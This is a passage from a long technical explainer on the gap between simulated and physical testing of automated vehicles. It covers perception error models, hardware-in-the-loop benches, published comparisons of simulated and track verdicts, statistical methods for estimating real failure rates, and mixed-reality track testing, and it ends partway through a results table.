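The researchers interviewed nine people, seven of whom they recruited through existing contacts, and didn't inspect the companies' test records. The interviews are good evidence that differences between development and deployment cause problems in practice, but they can't show how common or large those differences are.

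### Perfect object lists

One of the most common shortcuts is to leave out perception. The simulator already stores where everything is, so it can give the planning software a perfect list of objects with their positions and speeds. This saves a lot of computing time because the simulator doesn't have to produce camera images or lidar data. Euro NCAP allows this shortcut in some simulated tests.

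If a simulator gives the driving software a perfect list of nearby objects instead of sensor data, the test leaves out late detections. At 50 km/h, a car travels 4.2 metres during a 0.3-second delay. The list may also include a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a van, so the simulated car brakes before a real one could.

The list can also cause false alarms. Suppose it includes a person behind a high wall, whom no sensor on the car could detect. The planner may brake hard for someone who can't reach the road, which could cause a rear-end collision.

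*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) tested a planner with object lists that contained realistic errors, which raised its collision rate by up to 85%. The group was looking for errors that would cause trouble, so this figure shows how fragile the planner can be and doesn't predict its collision rate on the road.

### Perception error models

A perception error model takes the perfect list of objects and adds the kinds of mistakes real perception software makes. It can remove a pedestrian for a few moments or report one in the wrong place. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) proposed using such a model in place of sensors and perception software, with error rates set by hand.

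Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, learned the perception errors from data instead. They ran the perception software from Baidu's Apollo on 1,000 recorded scenes in which people had marked the true positions of objects, then fitted a statistical model to the differences between the software's output and those positions. The model divides the area around the car into zones 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, with four levels of visibility in each. For each combination of zone and visibility, it estimates how often the software loses or finds an object and how large its position errors are.

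The model also accounts for the previous moment, because errors tend to persist. Suppose the software detects a pedestrian in 90% of images. If every miss were independent, the chance of missing the next five images in a row would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But if the software has the same detection rate and an 80% chance of missing a pedestrian it has just missed, the chance is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 1 in 24. At ten images a second, five misses last half a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 6.9 metres in that time.

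Piazzoni and colleagues built error models for three sets of sensors and ran each one 500 times in three simulated scenarios. The table shows how often the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or the other vehicle.

| Scenario | Camera only | Lidar only | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower car ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both together | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

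In the pedestrian scenario, the camera-only system detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but it failed because its estimate of the pedestrian's position was wrong. Comparing only detection rates would not have shown this difference.

The method can reproduce only the errors its designers include. This model never generates false detections, so it can't show whether the car would brake for a pedestrian who isn't there. It also doesn't account for the weather. The true positions were available only twice a second, so the model can miss a detection gap shorter than half a second. Where recordings are scarce, it uses data from neighbouring zones.

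An error model also goes out of date. If engineers improve the perception software but keep the old model, the simulation will show collisions that the new software would avoid. Piazzoni and colleagues add that properly checking a model based on real data requires physical tests, because the model is meant to make the simulated car behave like the real one.

### End-to-end systems

Object lists and perception error models work only if the driving software accepts a list of objects. An end-to-end system turns camera images directly into a planned path or steering and brake commands, so there is nowhere to insert a list.

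Some end-to-end systems detect objects as an intermediate step. UniAD, for example, has separate modules for tracking and prediction. But these modules pass the planner learned vectors that encode more than positions and speeds. To test with a simple object list, engineers would have to build and train a different planner, and the results would apply to that planner rather than the original.

When an end-to-end system hits a pedestrian in simulation, engineers may struggle to tell whether it made a bad decision or reacted to an unrealistic image.

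### The wrong version or settings

A test can also use real software that differs from the released version. Perception software usually gives each object a confidence score and ignores objects below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.4 in the tested version and 0.6 in the released version, a pedestrian with a score of 0.5 is detected in the test but ignored after release, so the test misses a failure. If the thresholds are reversed, the test may produce a false alarm.

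A change in settings can disable a safeguard. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking in the car that killed Elaine Herzberg, so a test of a standard Volvo would have included a protection that Uber's car didn't have.

The remedy is to record the exact code, network, settings, map and sensor calibration with every result. When one changes, engineers can work out which tests to repeat.

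### Back-to-back tests

In a back-to-back test, engineers give the same inputs to two versions of the software, such as the original model and the compiled code, and compare the outputs. They might replay ten minutes of driving and investigate every moment when the brake commands differ by more than 0.1 m/s². In the pedestrian example, a difference of that size changes the stopping distance by about 15 centimetres.

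Comparing the model's outputs with the production system's is an easy way to find conversion errors, but it won't reveal a mistake that both share, such as failing to brake for a pedestrian.

Recorded inputs can also hide a difference. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) explains why with networks that control robots. Suppose a steering command depends on two inputs:

steering = *w*₁ × bend in the road + *w*₂ × distance from the lane centre

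In the recording, a careful driver stays in the centre of the lane, so the second input is always close to zero. Quantisation might round *w*₂ to zero without changing the output. If a gust of wind then pushes the car to one side on the road, the original network steers back, but the quantised one keeps drifting.

Closed-loop tests can expose this error, although their results are harder to compare. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that a simulator can give different results when it repeats the same test. Engineers therefore need several runs of each version to tell a real difference from ordinary variation.

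### Adding measured delays to a simulation

If engineers know how long the real car takes to respond, they can add that delay to the simulation. This corrects one of the largest errors in software tests and keeps their speed.

The CARLA experiment with UniAD and VAD rounded each measured delay down to a whole number of 0.05-second simulation steps. A delay of 0.13 seconds therefore became 0.1 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.4 metres in the missing 0.03 seconds.

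Engineers also need to measure the delays while the computer is as busy as it would be in the car, and to simulate them in the situations where they occur. UniAD, for example, is slow when it predicts a collision. If a simulation spreads those slow decisions randomly over the whole drive, most will fall on empty stretches of road and do no harm.

### Running production software in simulation

Testers can also run the released program itself in the simulator, which avoids differences in code and settings. Virtual Vehicle Research's *Transnational Testing, Operation and Certification of Automated Driving Systems* describes a shared interface that lets the same driving function run in both the CarMaker simulator and a test car.

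A program compiled for the car's processor often can't run directly on an ordinary computer. Engineers can recompile it, which may change its behaviour slightly, or use an emulator, a program that imitates the car's processor. Emulators are slow, and many don't reproduce the processor's timing, so the released program can make the right decision in simulation but make it too late in the car.

### Hardware-in-the-loop in detail

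A hardware bench measures that timing directly. For the crossing pedestrian, it repeats this cycle many times a second:

1. The simulator calculates the positions of the car and the pedestrian.
2. It produces the camera image and other sensor data for that moment.
3. The bench sends the data to the car's computer in the format that the real sensors would use, along with messages from the missing control units.
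4. The computer runs the production software and sends a brake command.
5. The simulator reads the command and calculates how the car slows down.

Cieszynski explains that the hardware shouldn't be able to distinguish simulated inputs from real ones. In Yuan and Kurdahi's set-up, the simulator sent six or three camera streams at ten images a second, and the driving computer returned 100 commands a second. They could also flip individual bits in the processor's memory registers to imitate hardware faults, which would be difficult to do safely in a moving car.

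The bench can introduce errors of its own. If it takes 0.05 seconds to produce and send each image, the simulated car travels another 0.7 metres before the computer receives it. Engineers have to measure this delay and allow for it, or the test may show a collision that the real car would avoid.

Detailed sensor simulation is often too slow for a test bench, so engineers may send the computer an object list instead. This makes the test less realistic. The perception software no longer runs, so the processor is less busy than it would be in the car and may respond too quickly.

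More hardware doesn't always remove the most important error. In the steering experiment, the researchers compared their simple model with a detailed vehicle simulation and with the hardware bench. Most of the difference appeared with the detailed simulation and the real steering hardware added little, so they could have found most of the error without building a bench.

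## How often do simulated and physical tests reach the same verdict?

Engineers can measure the combined effect of a simplified road and a simplified car by running the same scenario in simulation and physically, then comparing the verdicts. Each pair has one of four results:

| | Fails physically | Passes physically |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | Confirmed failure | False alarm |
| **Passes in simulation** | Missed failure | Confirmed pass |

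Few published experiments fill in all four cells, and those that do are small or use small cars.

### Track tests at GoMentum

The GoMentum project compared simulated and track verdicts for a full-size car. Before the track tests, the team built a virtual copy of part of the proving ground and simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario with the hesitating pedestrian. According to *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the car failed about 2% of them under the team's 2.5-metre rule.

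The team then chose seven scenarios for the track. Two had failed in simulation. Three had passed with settings close to those of failures, and two had passed with settings far from any failure.

| Simulated result | Scenarios | Track runs | Failed track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Pass, close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Pass, far from failures | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated failures recurred in five of eight physical runs (62.5%), and the simulated passes held in 14 of 15 (93.3%). Both figures are very uncertain. The results are consistent with a true recurrence rate anywhere from 24% to 91%, and with a true failure rate after a simulated pass of 0.2% to 32%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the runs repeat a handful of scenarios. The team also picked most of the passing scenarios for being risky, so these scenarios don't represent simulated passes in general.

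In the one missed failure, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres in one of its three runs. A scenario in the safest group had a smaller simulated distance, 5.45 metres, and passed every time. Here, the results at neighbouring settings were a better warning than the distance in a single simulated run.

Runs with the same verdict can also fail for different reasons. One scenario that failed in simulation failed twice on the track. In the first run, the software didn't detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In the second, it kept switching between yielding and overtaking. Both runs count as confirming the simulated failure, but fixing one fault would leave the other in place.

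Some of the disagreement arose because an operator started the dummy by hand on the track. To remove that error, the team took the timings recorded in four track runs and simulated each run five more times. It compared the paths using the Skorokhod metric, which gives the largest mismatch between two paths in metres or seconds. The real and simulated paths still differed by 5 to 11, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by 1 to 4. The team concluded that its simulator produced broadly similar runs but couldn't support guarantees about the real car.

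### A scaled car and its digital twin

Researchers can do many more physical runs with a toy-sized car. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested three neural networks that steer along a lane using camera images. They used a 1:16-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track and a digital twin, a virtual copy of the car and its surroundings. Each network first drove 50 laps in each environment without leaving the track.

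The group then corrupted the live camera images in 19 ways, such as adding blur or artificial fog, with five levels of severity. This gave 285 pairs of one-lap tests. A test failed if the car left the track, even briefly.

| Type of corruption | Pairs | Failed in simulation | Failed physically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Weather | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness and contrast | 45 | 27 | 38 |
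| Lower image quality | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| **Total** | **285** | **197** | **206** |

The totals are close, but some individual tests gave different verdicts in the two environments. Of the 86 simulated passes that the group followed up, 25 (29%) failed physically. Together with the totals, this implies that about 18 simulated failures passed physically, which nearly offsets those 25. The two environments therefore gave the same verdict in roughly 85% of pairs. Chance alone would produce agreement in about 59%, because around 70% of tests failed in each environment.

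Stocco and colleagues report a lower figure, "nearly 60%", because they compared severity scores rather than verdicts. Their score depends on where the car left the track and whether it recovered, so two cars that left the track on different bends count as a mismatch.

But the simulator overstated failures when the group used adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image calculated to mislead a network. The virtual car failed 32 of 36 tests and the physical car failed 22. One network failed eight of its 12 tests in simulation and none physically. Engineers couldn't correct this simulator by adding a fixed percentage to its failure rate, because it was too lenient for some disturbances and too harsh for others.

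The experiment also shows that comparing only the software's outputs can be misleading. The range of steering commands was statistically indistinguishable between the two environments, but the physical car followed a less smooth path. Real images are noisier, and the physical car took time to respond to commands.

The small car drove at no more than 5 km/h with no traffic, so its results don't transfer directly to full-size vehicles. The group also trained one version of each network on virtual images and another on real images, so each pair of tests differed in the system under test as well as the environment. Many corruptions were severe, so 29% is not an estimate of how often simulated passes fail in ordinary driving.

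### A left turn in the VVM project

In *Empirical Simulation Validation* (2023), Hungar, Temme and colleagues ran the same self-driving software on a proving ground and in simulation. Their work was part of VVM, a German project that developed ways to verify and validate automated vehicles. They used a full-size research car and seven scenarios, including following another automated car, passing a parked vehicle and turning left across oncoming traffic. The simulator replayed the other car's recorded movements, so that car behaved the same way in both environments.

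In the left-turn example, the software decided to turn before the other car arrived, both on the track and in simulation. The two paths were nearly the same, even though the sensor detections differed. The speeds stayed within 1 m/s of each other, a limit the group chose as an illustration.

That limit is loose for a collision test. If the simulated car is consistently 1 m/s too fast, it is 5 metres ahead of the real one after five seconds. The gap in traffic was also large enough to make the decision easy. Tests with a smaller gap would show whether differences in detection change the verdict.

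Hungar and colleagues conclude that simulation can reproduce reality accurately if engineers use valid models within their limits. They also warn that their lidar model produced too few ghost objects (detections of things that aren't there). A real car might brake for a ghost object that the simulated car never detects. Their presentation doesn't report how many simulated and physical verdicts matched.

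### Waabi's 99.7%

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, said in 2025 that its simulator was accurate enough to prove that its trucks were safe without driving them for miles on real roads, according to Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*.

Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, explains the method in *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025). Engineers recreate a real drive in the simulator, including the weather, the road and the other vehicles. They then let the same version of the driving software control a virtual truck for typically tens of seconds. They compare its path with the real truck's:

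realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7% for how closely the simulated and real paths match. This doesn't mean that 99.7% of tests had the same verdict, because almost identical paths can lead to opposite verdicts. For example, a simulated truck might pass a stopped car with 5 centimetres to spare, while the real truck drives 10 centimetres closer to the car and hits it.

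The size of the error is also unclear, because Urtasun doesn't define what the distance is relative to. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports her saying that the simulator can be accurate to within 10 centimetres for a truck moving at 30 metres per second. That fits the score if engineers divide the error by the distance the truck travels in one second, since 10 centimetres is about 0.3% of 30 metres. If they divide it by the distance travelled in 20 seconds, the same score would allow an error of 1.8 metres, or about half a lane.

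An average can also hide a few large errors. If 49 drives matched perfectly and the fiftieth was off by 5 metres, the average error would be only 10 centimetres.

Urtasun makes a good argument for comparing individual drives instead of overall statistics. A simulated truck and a real one might brake hard equally often, but the simulated one for pedestrians who don't exist and the real one for scraps of tyre. Similarly, in the scaled-car experiment, the simulated and physical tests had nearly the same number of failures, but many individual tests had different results.

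She told Tech Brew (2025) that matching trajectories across many situations that reflect reality basically proves there is "no difference between the real world and simulation". The published examples don't support a claim that broad, because they show routine manoeuvres, such as changing lanes for a vehicle on the shoulder and taking an exit. Waabi gave neither the number of pairs nor a table of verdicts. It also can't make a matching pair for a serious crash without staging the crash, so it has to extrapolate from ordinary driving to dangerous scenarios.

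### When simulators disagree with each other

Comparing two simulators costs far less than comparing a simulator with a test track. *SimFusion* (2026) found that a simpler simulator and a more detailed one disagreed mainly in safety-critical situations, which engineers most want to get right.

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses such disagreements to filter results. It runs each test in three simulators and treats a failure as genuine if it occurs in all three and as invalid otherwise.

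The filter removes some false alarms, but it can also discard real failures. If only one of the three simulators models reflections from wet asphalt, a detector that mistakes a reflection for a car will fail only there. The filter would then discard that failure because the two less accurate simulators missed it. And if none of them models the effect, all three will report a pass on a test that the real car would fail. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with physical tests.

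### How much evidence has the field published?

The same survey gives the best overview of the research. Lambertenghi and colleagues began with 4,195 publications and selected 235 studies that measure or reduce the reality gap. Of these, 132 compare simulation with reality directly or in matched tests, but many compare only sensor data, speeds or paths. Only 34 of the 235 report safety outcomes, such as collisions or time to collision.

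A cross-check of the survey's lists shows that 18 of the 132 direct comparisons report a safety outcome, and only four, including the scaled-car experiment, report pass/fail or disengagement rates.

| Studies | Number |
|---|---|
| Measure or reduce the reality gap | 235 |
| Compare simulation and reality directly | 132 |
| Also report a safety outcome | 18 |
| Also report pass/fail or disengagement rates | 4 |

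The survey covers only peer-reviewed work published in English since 2018, so it leaves out company reports such as Waabi's. Other researchers often can't calculate the missing figures, because 188 of the studies released no data, code or other material.

Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared sets of paired simulated and physical tests that report all four combinations of pass and fail verdicts. They also want separate results for routine scenarios and those close to the pass/fail boundary. If a simulator agreed with physical tests in 99% of easy scenarios and half of difficult ones, a single agreement percentage would mostly reflect the share of easy scenarios in the set.

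### What agreement means for a risk estimate

Three numbers link the simulated failure rate to the real one:

- *p* is the share of simulated tests that fail.
- *q* is the share of simulated failures that recur physically.
- *m* is the share of simulated passes that fail physically.

Real failures come either from simulated failures that recur or from simulated passes that turn out to be wrong:

real failure rate = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × *m*

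In an invented example, *p* is 1%, *q* is 62.5% and *m* is 3%. Of 10,000 scenarios drawn at random from real traffic, the vehicle fails 100 in simulation, and about 63 of those in physical tests too. It passes the other 9,900 in simulation but fails 297 of them in physical tests. That makes about 360 physical failures, a real failure rate of 3.6%, which is more than three times the simulated rate. Over 80% of those failures are in scenarios the vehicle passed in simulation.

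The two environments agree in about 97% of these scenarios, but most of those are easy passes, and the simulator misses four out of five failures that occur in physical tests.

Because passes are so much more common than failures, the result depends far more on *m* than on *q*:

| *q* | *m* | Real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 62.5% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 62.5% | 3% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 3% | 4.0% |
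| 62.5% | 5% | 5.6% |

### Why engineers must also re-run passes

Spending all the available track time on scenarios that failed in simulation is a good way to find faults, but it measures only *q*, the share of simulated failures that recur on the track. Suppose that every scenario one simulator passes also passes on the track, while 3% of those another simulator passes fail there. If 62.5% of simulated failures recur for both, re-running those failures gives the same result for each, and the engineers can't tell which simulator is safe to rely on.

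To estimate *m*, the share of simulated passes that would fail in a physical test, testers need to repeat a random sample of those passes physically. If all 200 physical re-runs pass, *m* may still be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. This limit is the same whether the 200 were drawn from a thousand simulated passes or a billion.

With *p* at 1% and *q* at 62.5%, the real failure rate could be as high as 2.1%. If engineers fixed every fault the simulator found, without introducing new ones, the first part of the formula would fall to zero, but the 1.5% would remain. They could have reached the same limit with 200 random physical tests and no simulator.

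Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 re-runs without a failure, or more than 60 days at 48 runs a day.

Stocco and colleagues found that simulated passes were more likely to fail physically when the network had been more uncertain in simulation. They measured uncertainty by running the network repeatedly on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and seeing how much its steering varied. Of the 42 passes with above-median uncertainty, 21 failed physically, compared with four of the other 44. Physically testing only the more uncertain passes would therefore find 21 of the 25 missed failures with about half the runs, but 9% of the untested passes would be failures.

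### Why more simulations can't remove model error

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers need to estimate the risk that remains after testing, not just count the scenarios they have covered. It proposes measuring the probability that a vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet on the road.

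Counting the faults that testing uncovers can be misleading because some faults matter much more than others. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of IBM software in which over 60% of faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years. Fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

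For the same reason, carefully chosen scenarios aren't always better than ordinary driving. Suppose a fault appears at only one type of junction, and engineers divide their tests equally among 100 types of scenario. If that junction makes up 0.1% of real driving, it comes up ten times as often in their tests as in ordinary driving. If it makes up 20%, it comes up 20 times as often in ordinary driving, which would probably reveal the fault sooner.

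Zhao and colleagues then split the difference between a simulated failure rate and a measured real one into three parts:

difference = sampling error in simulation + simulator bias + sampling error in physical tests

More simulations shrink only the first part and more physical tests only the third, so the bias remains until engineers improve the simulator.

The paper proposes accepting a simulator if engineers can be 95% confident that the two rates differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. In its invented example, a near miss counts as a failure and the tolerance is 2 percentage points. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%.

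| Simulator | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the difference is within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2,000 runs | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Original, 4,000 runs | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved, 2,000 runs | 58 | 2.9% | Just over 95% |

Nearly all of the gain in the second row comes from the estimate happening to move closer to 3.4%, rather than from the larger number of simulations. If the estimate had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the confidence from 83% to 84%, and an unlimited number would have raised it only to 85%.

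In the same example, 50,000 runs of the improved simulator give a rate of 2.83%. After allowing for the 2-point tolerance, the paper puts the real rate between 0.7% and 5.0%, with 90% confidence. The 500 road scenarios alone put it between 1.8% and 5.0%, with 95% confidence. The simulations haven't lowered the upper limit, which is the one that matters for safety.

A tighter tolerance would help but requires more road data. For a tolerance of half a percentage point, engineers would need about 5,000 road scenarios even if the simulator had no bias.

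Zhao and colleagues present this as a first model and acknowledge several weaknesses. Two failure rates can match even if the failures are different, which is Urtasun's objection to overall statistics. The method also treats a missed hazard and a false alarm alike, although a missed hazard is much worse. Its calculations break down when failures are very rare, as they should be for a road-ready vehicle.

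### Using both kinds of data in one estimate

Simulation can make estimates from physical tests more precise if engineers have paired simulated and physical tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe a method for doing this, *Sim2Val*, which uses a statistical technique called control variates.

Suppose a car fails 3.4% of 500 physical tests and 3.0% of the same 500 scenarios in simulation. Over 50,000 random scenarios, it fails only 2.5% in simulation. The 500 scenarios were therefore slightly harder than usual, and the engineers can adjust for this. The simplest way is to subtract the 0.5-point difference between the two simulated rates from the physical rate, which gives 2.9%. It doesn't matter if the simulator consistently underestimates the failure rate, because the engineers use it only to compare one set of scenarios with another.

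The gain depends on the correlation between paired results, written *ρ*. With the best adjustment and a very large number of simulations:

equivalent number of physical tests = actual number ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

500 physical tests are worth about 2,600 if the correlation is 0.9, and 667 if it is 0.5. In the earlier invented example, where the verdicts agreed in 97% of scenarios, the correlation is only 0.32, so 500 tests are worth about 556. Agreement on easy passes adds very little information. Measurements such as the closest distance to a pedestrian may correlate better than verdicts do, because they also distinguish a narrow pass from a comfortable one.

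Another option is conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a safety margin. Suppose engineers have 99 random pairs of simulated and real tests, and calculate how much closer the real car came to the pedestrian in each pair. They sort the differences from smallest to largest and take the 95th, which might be 2 metres. If the next simulated car stays 5 metres away, they predict that the real car will stay at least 3 metres away. These predictions are right at least 95% of the time on average, whatever causes the simulator's errors.

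That guarantee holds only if the new scenarios come from the same mix of conditions as the original pairs. It also applies to the average over all tests, not to each test. If 5% of scenarios involve a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, the prediction could be wrong in all of them and still be right 95% of the time overall.

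## Can a real vehicle be tested safely against virtual traffic?

Engineers can use a real car and simulate only the things it might hit. The car still brakes with its own hardware, and nobody gets hurt if it drives through a virtual pedestrian. Of the three common ways to do this, one puts the car on a roller bench, where it stays in one place and almost everything around it is simulated. The other two use an empty track, where the simulator either sends the virtual pedestrian's position to the planning software or adds the pedestrian to the live camera and lidar data.

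| Component | Roller bench | Objects sent to the planner | Objects drawn into sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Simulated | Real track | Real track |
| Actors | Simulated | Simulated, sometimes mixed with real ones | Simulated, sometimes mixed with real ones |
| Perception | Simulated data, or real sensors receiving artificial signals | Skipped for virtual actors | Real data with virtual objects added |
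| Localisation | Simulated | Real | Real |
| Actuation | Real brakes and drivetrain, simulated movement | Real | Real |
| ECU and driving software | Real | Real | Real |

### A car on rollers

A roller bench, or dynamometer, lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. A test with a crossing pedestrian repeats this loop:

1. The simulator works out what the sensors would detect and sends matching signals to the car.
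2. The ADS commands the brakes, which slow the wheels and the rollers.
3. The bench measures the wheels' speed and force.
4. The simulator calculates how far the car would have moved, then updates the scene.

dSPACE's *Why do we perform VIL Tests?*, from a company that supplies test equipment, recommends sending signals to the sensors over the air, without altering the car. For radar, a device in front of the car can receive the radio wave and return an artificial echo. A real echo from a pedestrian 30 metres away takes 0.2 microseconds to come back, so the device has to reproduce that delay.

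The bench tests the production electronics and brakes together, but a tyre on a roller doesn't grip as it would on wet asphalt. The simulator still has to model how the car slides, leans and turns. On a track, the car physically makes those movements. Track testing also avoids the cost of large rollers and over-the-air equipment, as *XILS Credibility Assessment and Scenario Representativeness Methodology Based on Geometric Similarity Analysis* (2025) points out.

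### Sending virtual road users to the planner

On a track, satellite positioning measures the real car's position, and the simulator places a virtual copy of the car on a matching digital map. Virtual road users react to that copy. The simulator sends their positions to the real car, whose software plans a response. The car then brakes or steers, and the loop repeats with its new position.

IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Cars Learn About Road Hazards Through Augmented Reality* describes testing a real car against virtual traffic, the method Feng and colleagues used for their track tests at Mcity. The virtual cars can arrive on time in every run, however many there are. If the real car slows down, they can slow down or wait, which is hard to arrange with several dummies on platforms.

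The University of Waterloo in Canada has a full-size research car, a Lincoln MKZ called the UW Moose, that can mix real and virtual traffic. The university's *How UW Moose was used to create a self-driving platoon* (2024) describes an experiment in which the Moose followed a virtual car through stop-and-go traffic while a person drove a real car behind it. The Moose's sensors detected the real car. The simulator supplied the virtual car, which never appeared in the camera image, and the object tracker combined the two cars into one list.

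It was also invisible to the person behind, who saw the Moose stop for no apparent reason. A car that brakes hard for a virtual pedestrian could therefore cause a real rear-end collision. Virtual traffic removes the danger of hitting the target, but the car could still hurt real people nearby or swerve into a real barrier.

*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that connects 14 full-size automated cars to virtual traffic. People in driving simulators can control virtual cars, so a human driver can cut in front of an automated car on the track without physically being in its path.

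When a safety operator takes over, the platform keeps running the driving software in parallel to estimate whether it would have handled the situation.

### What skipping perception leaves out

Sending objects directly to the planner has the same weaknesses as the perfect object lists used in software tests. The car's cameras and lidar are running, but they aren't used to detect the virtual pedestrian, so the test can't reveal a missed or late detection.

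To make the test more realistic, engineers can delay the virtual objects and hide those that are out of range or behind something else. A demonstration of WISE Sim, the University of Waterloo's simulator, includes all three effects.

### Drawing virtual objects into sensor data

The third method adds the virtual pedestrian before perception, so the software has to detect it. The simulator uses the car's measured position and direction to work out where the pedestrian should appear, then renders the pedestrian without the background. For each pixel, it blends the two images:

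mixed pixel = *α* × virtual colour + (1 − *α*) × real colour

Here *α* is 1 where the virtual pedestrian is solid and 0 where there is only background. The ADS processes the mixed image and drives the real car, and the simulator uses the car's new position to draw the next image.

This formula always puts the virtual pedestrian in front. If the pedestrian should be behind a real parked van, the simulator needs the van's distance so it can leave out the part of the pedestrian that the van hides. Lidar makes this easier because it measures distance, so the simulator can keep whichever surface is closer in each direction.

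Other effects are harder to add. The pedestrian needs a shadow and the right lighting, and has to appear in the same place in every sensor's data. If the simulator changes only the camera and lidar data, the real radar still shows an empty road, and software that compares the sensors may reject the pedestrian as a false detection.

*Mixed Reality Testing Pushes the Boundaries of AV Safety*, by the self-driving truck company Waabi, describes adding many simulated road users to the sensor data of a real truck on a test track. Waabi says it can also change the weather and lighting, and that the whole process takes a few milliseconds on the truck's own computer. But virtual rain doesn't wet the track, so the truck still brakes on dry asphalt.

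### Delay and positioning errors

The simulator has to keep up with the real car. *Sim-on-Wheels*, a system that draws virtual hazards into the live sensor data of a full-size car, runs at about 10 frames per second, according to a co-author. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 1.4 metres between frames. A hazard that appears just after one frame may therefore reach the software up to 0.1 seconds late, plus the time needed to draw it.

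Messages between the car and the simulator also take time. If a virtual car is approaching at 50 km/h and its position arrives 0.2 seconds late, it appears 2.8 metres behind where it should be. The receiving software can correct most of this if each message includes the time and the car's speed:

current position ≈ last position + speed × delay

The prediction works well when the virtual car holds a steady speed. If the car starts braking at 8 m/s² just after sending the message, the prediction is off by ½ × 8 × 0.2², or 16 centimetres, after 0.2 seconds.

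The correction also requires synchronised clocks. Cui and colleagues report that one of their methods is accurate to 10 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 centimetres. Another is accurate to 50 nanoseconds, which makes the error negligible.

The platform tracks cars without communication equipment through roadside sensors and keeps each car's virtual copy within 10 centimetres of its measured position. The roadside units can take up to 200 milliseconds to send data, and a car at 50 km/h covers 10 centimetres in 7 milliseconds. The platform would therefore have to predict the car's movement to achieve that accuracy at town speeds.

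Small errors in direction can matter more than errors in position. The UW Moose's satellite receiver is accurate to about 2 centimetres, according to the University of Waterloo. But if a car's measured direction is off by one degree, a virtual pedestrian 50 metres ahead appears 87 centimetres too far to one side. That is almost half the width of a car, enough to turn a collision into a near miss.

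Running the simulator on the car, as the Moose does, avoids delays from a radio link. But if the simulator shares a computer with the driving software being tested, it can slow that software down.

Virtual traffic saves the time spent calibrating and resetting dummies, but each run still needs a real car and takes place in real time. If a run takes three minutes instead of ten, a team can complete 160 in an eight-hour day instead of 48. If a software test takes 30 seconds, a thousand simulators running at once complete 1,000 tests in that time.

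### The Waterloo comparison

*Modes of Automated Driving System Scenario Testing* (Antkiewicz, Kahn and colleagues, 2020), a study from the University of Waterloo and the motoring organisation AAA, compares four ways of testing the same car: simulation, a closed course with real road users, a closed course with surrogates such as dummies, and mixed reality. In mixed reality, the real car drives on a closed course among virtual objects.

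The team ran six scenarios with the UW Moose, involving pedestrians, other vehicles and debris on the road. It compared the methods on eight criteria:

- realism
- effort and cost
- agility
- scalability
- controllability
- accuracy and precision
- safety
- the need for access to the ADS's internals

The last criterion makes mixed reality more practical for a developer than for an outside tester who buys the car from a dealer, because adding a virtual pedestrian requires access to the car's software or sensor data.

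The study also describes several ways of mixing real and virtual data and ends with 12 recommendations for choosing a method. Antkiewicz and colleagues recommend combining methods. They left out public-road driving because it needs a different approach from testing predefined scenarios.

Steimle and colleagues explain that the strengths and weaknesses come from their experience of running the six scenarios. These judgements are useful for planning a test programme, particularly because the same team used every method with the same car. But they come from one project and don't show how often mixed reality would give the same result as a physical test.

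### A small car in four environments

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did compare verdicts. They used a small DonkeyCar with a camera and a lidar-like depth sensor on indoor tracks with stationary obstacles. Cameras around the room tracked reflective markers on the car and sent its position to the simulator.

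The group tested two driving systems. An end-to-end network, trained on about 180,000 real images, turned each camera image into driving commands. A modular system used the depth sensor to find obstacles, then planned and followed a path around them.

Each system drove in up to four environments. The first was entirely real and the second entirely simulated. In the third, which the group called vehicle-in-the-loop, the real car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In the fourth, mixed reality, the real car received real sensor data with virtual obstacles added.

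The easy course had obstacles on straight sections, and the hard course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A third course was in a different room, with an unfamiliar background. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

| System and course | Real | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
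| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
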